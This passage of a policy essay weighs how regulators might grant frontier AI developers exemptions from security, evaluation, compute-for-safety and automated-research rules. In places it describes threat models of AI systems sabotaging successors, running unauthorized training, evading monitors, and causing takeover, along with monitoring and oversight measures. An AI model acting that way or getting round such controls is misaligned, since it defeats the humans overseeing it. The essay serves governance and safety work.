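Another option is to help with costs, as the UK has tried to do for small banks. By 2015 its regulator had promised clearer guidance, an agreed plan for each applicant and a streamlined review for banks whose failure would not threaten the financial system. The CMA thought it was too early to judge the results. In a more recent letter to a member of the House of Lords, Sam Woods of the Prudential Regulation Authority described a simplified internal-model approach for medium-sized mortgage lenders as still exploratory. In ProMarket's *The Anticompetitive Effects of Current Capital Regulation*, Benetton explains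 that giving small lenders their own models would increase competition, though by less than abolishing the large lenders' models. It would also slightly reduce interest rates, whereas abolition would raise them.

The cost of applying helps to discourage weak applications, and a subsidy would reduce that effect. Refunding part of the cost only after approval would preserve most of it. Suppose a regulator refunds $10 million of the $20 million cost to approved applicants, and approves 90% of equivalent programs and 20% of weaker ones. The expected cost falls to $11 million for a developer with an equivalent program but only to $18 million for one with a weaker program.

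Regulators could also limit how much any exemption saves, as the 72.5% floor on bank capital does. Applied to the £100 mortgage alone, the floor would require a bank with its own model to hold £2.03 instead of £1, while its small rival would hold £2.80. GlobalCapital's *CYBG's IRB boost shows how UK big banks benefit* predicted that the floor would narrow the gap between the two groups. The drawback is that the inventor of a better method gains less from it.

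Size thresholds spare the smallest firms this problem but can shift it to firms just above the threshold. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi and Zhang found that the share of the wage bill spent on compliance was about 47% greater at firms with around 500 employees than at the smallest firms. The share was also 18% greater than at large firms, according to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*, which lists fixed costs, tiered rules and uneven enforcement as possible reasons.

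The FRONTIER Act's lower tier could favour the largest developers if it included an equivalence clause. If a developer at the tier's threshold of $1 billion over three years spent all the money on compute, a 2% saving would be $20 million, exactly the cost of the application. On the same assumptions, a developer at the $10 billion threshold would save $200 million.

Raising the threshold would spare more developers, but a developer's budget is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. Epoch AI notes that once competitors learn what worked at the frontier, they could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. A smaller developer with a dangerous model should therefore meet the same standard of proof as a large one, and should get help paying for the evidence.

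## How would the exemption work for particular frontier AI rules?

How strongly a developer can prove equivalence depends on the rule it wants to replace. An exemption would work well for individual security controls and partly for outside evaluation. It would work much less well for a requirement to devote a minimum share of compute to safety research, or a limit on using new models to automate AI research, because nobody has measured how much risk either rule would remove. The EU's code of practice already contains versions of the security and evaluation rules, while the compute and automation rules are only proposals.

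| Rule | Goal | Does anyone know what the rule achieves? | What could count as proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed security controls for model weights | Stop thieves from copying the weights | For many single controls, but not for a whole security program | Measurements and attacks showing that the substitute stops the same thieves |
| Outside evaluation before release | Find dangers that the developer missed or played down | Not yet, but testers could measure it | Independent testers find as many planted dangers with the new method |
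| Minimum share of compute for safety research | Learn how to make AI safe, and leave less compute for making it more capable | Only the effect on compute | Audited compute records, but nothing yet for the research |
| Limit on using new models to automate AI research | Keep an untested model from sabotaging its successors, and slow progress | Only rough forecasts of the slowdown | For narrow uses, evidence that the model cannot affect its successors |

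### Security controls for model weights

The payment-card industry already has an exemption of this kind. Its security standard prescribes network controls, maps of where card data travels, and particular tests. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) explains that a business that has trouble following the standard as written may use other measures if it can demonstrate that they achieve the same objectives.

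Mitch and colleagues also show why a developer might need such a clause. A rule requiring a fence around dangerous chemicals makes little sense for a laboratory on an open university campus, where controlling access to the building would work better. A developer that rents computers in a data center could have the same difficulty with a rule written for companies that own the data center.

Suppose a rule lets staff handle unencrypted weights only in a guarded room with no network connection. A developer proposes instead to decrypt the weights only inside sealed hardware, after two employees from different teams approve. The reviewer can compare how well the two arrangements stop each kind of thief. The room may keep out hackers but do little to stop a bribed employee who is allowed inside. The developer's proposal stops one bribed employee, but not two working together, and it may use a network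 that hackers can attack.

The FAA let the Cirrus airplane's strengths make up for its weakness in recovering from spins. That approach would be a mistake here, because a thief can choose the weakest route. The substitute should do at least as well as the rule against every kind of thief the rule stops.

In the card industry, some of the scanning tools used to certify businesses failed to detect known flaws consistently, so businesses with serious weaknesses received certificates. A regulator who used such a tool to compare two security measures could rate a weak one as highly as a strong one. For frontier AI, Mitch and colleagues describe a possible regime in which government testers would try to break in themselves.

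### Outside evaluation before release

Developers accept a check before release but differ on its form. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that OpenAI wants independent assessment and evaluation "gates" that a model must pass before deployment. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft bill from Anthropic that would block only models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Such a threshold would help a reviewer, because an alternative evaluation would only have to be as good as the required one at finding dangers of that size.

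Independence is part of the goal of a rule requiring outside evaluation, so a developer could not replace the evaluators with its own staff, however skilled. It could reasonably ask to change the evaluation's length or method, or the evaluators' access. For example, it might offer ten days with the model and full access to company records instead of twenty days with the model alone.

Testers could measure how many problems each method finds that the developer's staff miss. Suppose they plant dangerous abilities and weaknesses in copies of a model, and the staff miss 20 of them. One outside team finds 12 of the 20 in twenty days, and another finds 13 in ten days with the extra access. The shorter method looks slightly better, but with so few cases it could be 25 percentage points worse. If both methods really find 60% of what the staff miss, testers would need to try each method on nearly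 400 missed problems to have a good chance of showing that the shorter one is no more than ten points worse. That is too many for one application, but a regulator could build up a shared collection over several applications.

A developer's records and tests of its model cannot fully replace each other. ARI points out that testing a model can reveal that it crossed a danger threshold and its developer did nothing, while inspecting the developer can reveal that it never ran the tests. ARI also counts a company's internal use of a model as deployment, because a model can become dangerous before its public release. An exemption that shortened the evaluation before public release should therefore specify what the developer must finish before its own staff start using the model.

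### The AI Futures Project's proposals

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, responded in August with tentative proposals for US rules. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their compute to serve outside customers. To let training resume, the government would then choose between two rules:

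- Companies would use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for transparent safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable.
- Companies would use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to conduct or assist AI research.

The compute rule would require a drastic change. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's own accounts, in which at most 27–38% of the company's compute spending went to serving paying customers. About 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026.

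The research has to be transparent because a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from work that also makes models more capable. Companies would publish their code and results by default, so a company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals. Auditors would approve exceptions, for example for code that reveals a model's design. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and raise it once the publication rules worked.

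The harder alternative is to limit risk itself. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would cap it at about 1% a month. That figure comes from a worked example in which a full-speed race to superhuman AI has a 75% chance of ending in takeover, and careful regulation cuts that to about 40%. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the combined risk would reach 40% after 17 months. The AI Futures Project itself calls this limit enormously high.

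It still argues that the ceiling is better in principle. A fixed compute share gains most of its extra time while models are fairly weak, but extra time is more useful later, when the danger is greater and the models can help with safety research. A ceiling also rewards precautions other than slowing down, such as using a less efficient but safer design or withdrawing a model that misbehaves, and it lets a company move faster when it has good evidence that this is safe.

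The AI Futures Project fears that companies would press assessors to call their models safe. It also worries that a government could use the ceiling to punish a company it disliked, since nobody could prove that an assessor's judgment was biased. A compute share applies equally to every company, and a breach is easier to see. The ceiling might also lead companies to neglect research that pays off only in the long run, because it rewards low risk now.

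A risk ceiling would not need an equivalence clause, because it already lets the company choose how to stay under it. A developer might seek one for a fixed rule such as the compute share.

### A developer offers 10% instead of 25%

Suppose the 25% floor is in force and a developer applies to spend only 10% of its compute on transparent safety research. In place of the other 15%, it offers three measures of the kind the AI Futures Project hopes a risk ceiling would encourage. AI monitors would check the work of its internal agents. The developer would not train its models to make their written reasoning look good, so that the reasoning remains useful evidence of what they are doing. A named executive could withdraw any model from internal use.

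The reviewer should first ask where the other 15% of compute would go. If it went to capability research, that work's share of the company's compute would rise from 5% to 20%. If it went to serving customers, capability research would stay at 5%, preserving the slowdown the rule was meant to produce. Auditors could check where the compute went, so the reviewer would have a baseline for judging whether the developer had matched that slowdown.

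The share of compute required for safety research has no measured basis. The AI Futures Project offers 25% only as an example. ptd (2026) separately calls for the same share in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, basing it on nuclear plants, which often spend 20–30% of their capital costs on safety. Gan lists other figures, including OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of the compute it had secured by then and a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets.

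Gan's economic model shows how much the answer depends on assumptions. Gan assumes that half of what a company learns about safety at a 5% safety share needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from work such as studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so quadrupling the share doubles it. The table applies Gan's formulas to the two shares, assuming that the extra compute is taken from serving customers and that capability research continues at full speed.

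| Share of compute for safety | Speed of safety learning | Chance of catastrophe, if 75% at a 5% share | Chance of catastrophe, if 25% at a 5% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 75% | 25% |
| 10% | 1.21 | about 65% | about 20% |
| 25% | 1.62 | about 46% | about 12% |

The developer's three measures would have to remove about 19 percentage points of risk in one case and 8 in the other. Gan takes the 75% starting risk from the AI Futures Project's example, adds 25% as a lower case, and describes the results as a scenario built on judgments, not as estimates. Gan also considers a case in which nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute. A 25% share would then speed up learning by only 12% and a 10% share by 4%, so almost any useful measure could match the floor. A developer could argue for that assumption and a regulator for the opposite one, and no existing data would settle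 the dispute.

The regulator has three options. The first is to give credit only for what auditors can count. If the monitors used 6% of the company's compute, the regulator might count that toward the floor. The developer would reach only 16%, and its application would fail. A published credit rate would apply to everyone, which would make favoritism difficult. But credits would reflect the resources a precaution uses, not what it achieves, so readable reasoning and the executive's veto would earn almost no credit. Companies would also have a reason to relabel ordinary work as monitoring.

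A better use of this approach is to let developers change the timing of their safety research. In Gan's model, a company that starts with more than a third of its compute on safety and then tapers off reduces the chance of catastrophe to 51%. A constant share of 14.8%, which costs customers the same, reduces it only to 58%. Starting high works better because knowledge gained early reduces all later risk. A regulator could accept a schedule like this without comparing research with an executive's veto, though it would still be relying on a model.

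The second option is to judge the whole program against the risk ceiling, without a baseline. All three measures would then count, but the result could depend on who the assessors were. If three assessors put the monthly risk at 0.3%, 0.8% and 3%, the average would be about 1.4% and the developer would fail. Without the highest estimate, the average would be 0.55% and the developer would pass.

The third option is to admit that nobody can prove equivalence and allow a temporary experiment, as OSHA can for new safety techniques. The developer might run its program for six months, give the freed compute to customers and publish its research. The AI Futures Project recommends pilots with safety shares of 5–20%. If several companies tried different shares, the regulator could compare how much useful research each produced. Differences in talent would make the comparison less reliable, and the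 regulator still wouldn't know how much risk the research removed.

The experiment is the best choice while the floor is untested, because it doesn't require anyone to prove a claim. Credits could follow for monitoring and other work that uses measurable amounts of compute. The ceiling should wait until assessors have a record that outsiders can check.

The group's newer proposal avoids part of this problem. In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed a cap on compute for capability research. Companies could divide the rest between customers, safety research and other uses, so a developer would not need an exemption to use less compute for safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by a year, which they think would probably not be enough to prevent a takeover.

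### Limits on automated AI research

The nine-month rule is meant to delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals. It would also give the public access to models before companies used them internally for AI research. Nine months is a best guess, and the rule's effect would change over time. In its October assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a nine-month-old model is about as far behind the newest one as an 18-month-old model used to be. An alternative that matched the rule one year could therefore fall short the next.

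The wording of the rule is also uncertain. A reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal objected that it would be hard to decide when training ends. A developer that kept adjusting a model after its main training run might have to restart the nine months each time, or might claim that it never had to restart them.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends two measures that a developer might offer instead. One is to keep a thorough understanding of how it trains and tests its systems as AI takes over the work. The other is to detect internal agents that misuse compute, for example by starting unauthorized training runs. A developer could test its detection tools with planted incidents, but could not show that the tools would catch a model trying to evade them.

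Evidence of human oversight is easier to audit. ARI would have developers report every quarter how much compute goes to autonomous research, what share of the results people examine, and whether people can still step in before the company uses the results. If AI agents made 10,000 code changes a day and staff examined 500 of them, the share would be 5%. If the agents' output grew tenfold and staff still examined 500 changes, it would fall to 0.5%. A regulator could make an exemption end automatically when the share fell below a set level.

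A narrow exemption would be much easier to justify than a general one. For example, a developer might want to use a new model only to read records of older models' work and report suspicious behavior, with no power to change code or training data. Auditors could check those permissions. The new model might still fail to report something it should, so the developer should keep the older monitor running too.

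IFP, a think tank, proposes restricting automated research activities only when they cross a danger threshold, so fewer companies would need exemptions. In August it found limited evidence that partial automation was speeding up AI progress overall, and it wanted any policy to have low costs if the danger proved small. METR's later estimate strengthens the case for setting the thresholds now.

### The terms of an exemption

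The developer should carry the burden of proof, as employers do when they ask OSHA for an exemption, but "more likely than not" is too weak a standard where a mistake could be irreversible. For filters and testing methods, regulators could borrow the stricter standard that drug trials use.

The regulator should set the margin as a number before testing starts. The NRC did this for reactor fires, while the EU's code leaves the size of its safety margin to the developer. The margin has to be larger than the measurement error. For compute records, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue on their proposal's website that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. Auditors might therefore be unable to tell whether a developer met a compute floor or fell one percentage point short.

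Before a developer stops following the original rule, it should run both methods side by side for a trial period. This would produce the comparison that Aurora's three-month waiver for its truck beacons lacked. It would also relieve some of the pressure that slow reviews create. Mitch and colleagues report that delays in the US program for approving cloud services led some federal agencies to use uncertified ones.

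Monitoring has to continue after approval, under conditions that the developer cannot predict. Volkswagen was able to rig its cars to pass emissions tests because it knew the test conditions in advance. Monitoring also needs a secure budget. The US office that enforces health-privacy rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while incidents and complaints rose sharply. Developers with exemptions could pay for their own monitoring through a fund run by the regulator.

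An exemption should lapse automatically on a fixed date, and sooner if the developer changes the model or the safeguard. OSHA's oldest variance, which covers the sides of a galvanizing tank, has been in effect since 1976. That may be harmless, but computer security measures become outdated faster. US officials went more than a decade without updating their cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and some plants found that the guidance no longer applied to them. A year would be a reasonable limit for most AI safeguards.

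The regulator should publish each decision, including the test, margin and conditions, so that later applicants can learn from it. Applicants can learn from OSHA's variances in this way, but not from the European Commission's private talks with AI developers.

Penalties for false claims must outweigh the savings, as the diesel cases showed. ARI's proposal would punish knowingly false statements but protect a company that corrects its own errors in good faith, and it would never punish a truthful disclosure alone. Without that protection, a developer that found a fault in its approved program would have a reason to hide it. Dean and Larsen suggest putting compute disclosures in the safety frameworks that California requires, then moving them to financial reports, where misreporting carries more liability.

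Every alternative should have to meet a fixed minimum, a lesson from the output floor on bank capital. For compute, the minimum could be a number, such as 10% for safety research, regardless of any credits the developer earned. For security, it would have to be a specific measure, such as encrypting stored weights. Developers must not be able to influence the minimum, as European banks can when their own default estimates lower their floor. ARI would also forbid any new safety standard that gives the public a smaller safety margin than the previous one, and the same principle could apply to the minimum.

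Some rules should allow no exemption at all. After the Grenfell Tower fire, England banned combustible walls on tall residential blocks and stopped accepting fire tests as an alternative. The closest AI equivalents are safeguards against irreversible harm that no test can yet compare with a substitute. Exemptions should also be unavailable for the rules that let outsiders check everything else, including incident reporting, auditors' access and full accounts of a company's compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that companies could evade almost any limit on AI development by doing the forbidden work on computers that nobody monitors. A developer allowed to replace its compute accounts with some other measure would also remove the evidence that it was meeting the terms of its exemption.
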